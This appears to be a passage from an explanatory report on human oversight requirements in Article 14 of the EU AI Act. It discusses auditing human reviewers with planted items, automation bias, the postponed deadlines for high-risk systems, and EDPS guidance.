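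A reasonable arrangement would be to tell reviewers that the audit exists and what it records, show each reviewer's scores only to that reviewer and one trainer, and delete the scores after a fixed time. Managers would see only team results. The company should not base pay or dismissal on individual scores, because a few months of planted items can't measure one person precisely enough.

### What Article 14 asks for

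Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
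- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in listed fields such as education and asylum, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI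 Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to test overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes the provider responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload. The Act requires deployers to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include awareness of automation bias, and that measures to raise awareness must work in practice.

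They also explain why a violation would be hard to prove. A single bad decision can't show that someone relies on the machine too much, and recreating the working conditions for an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to depend on experts who examine the records, such as how long people took to decide. In the experiment that compared four approval prompts, people needed a median of 16 seconds for even the shortest one, so hundreds of two-second approvals would be strong evidence that nobody read the prompts. An audit with planted items would provide more direct evidence, because it records many decisions on items whose correct answers are known.

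Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which is unfair under the provider's rule. The employer might disagree, and a court would apply discrimination law instead. A company that plants such a case in an audit has to say whose definition it uses. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject too many correct outputs. The company would miss this if it planted only bad actions.

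The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more practical than the Act. It recommends external audits, second reviews and simulated faults, and suggests examining more decisions where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. But it offers no legal interpretation, and it calls for standard measures of oversight because none exist yet. It doesn't specify how many test items to use, the minimum hit rate or what should happen when a reviewer falls short.
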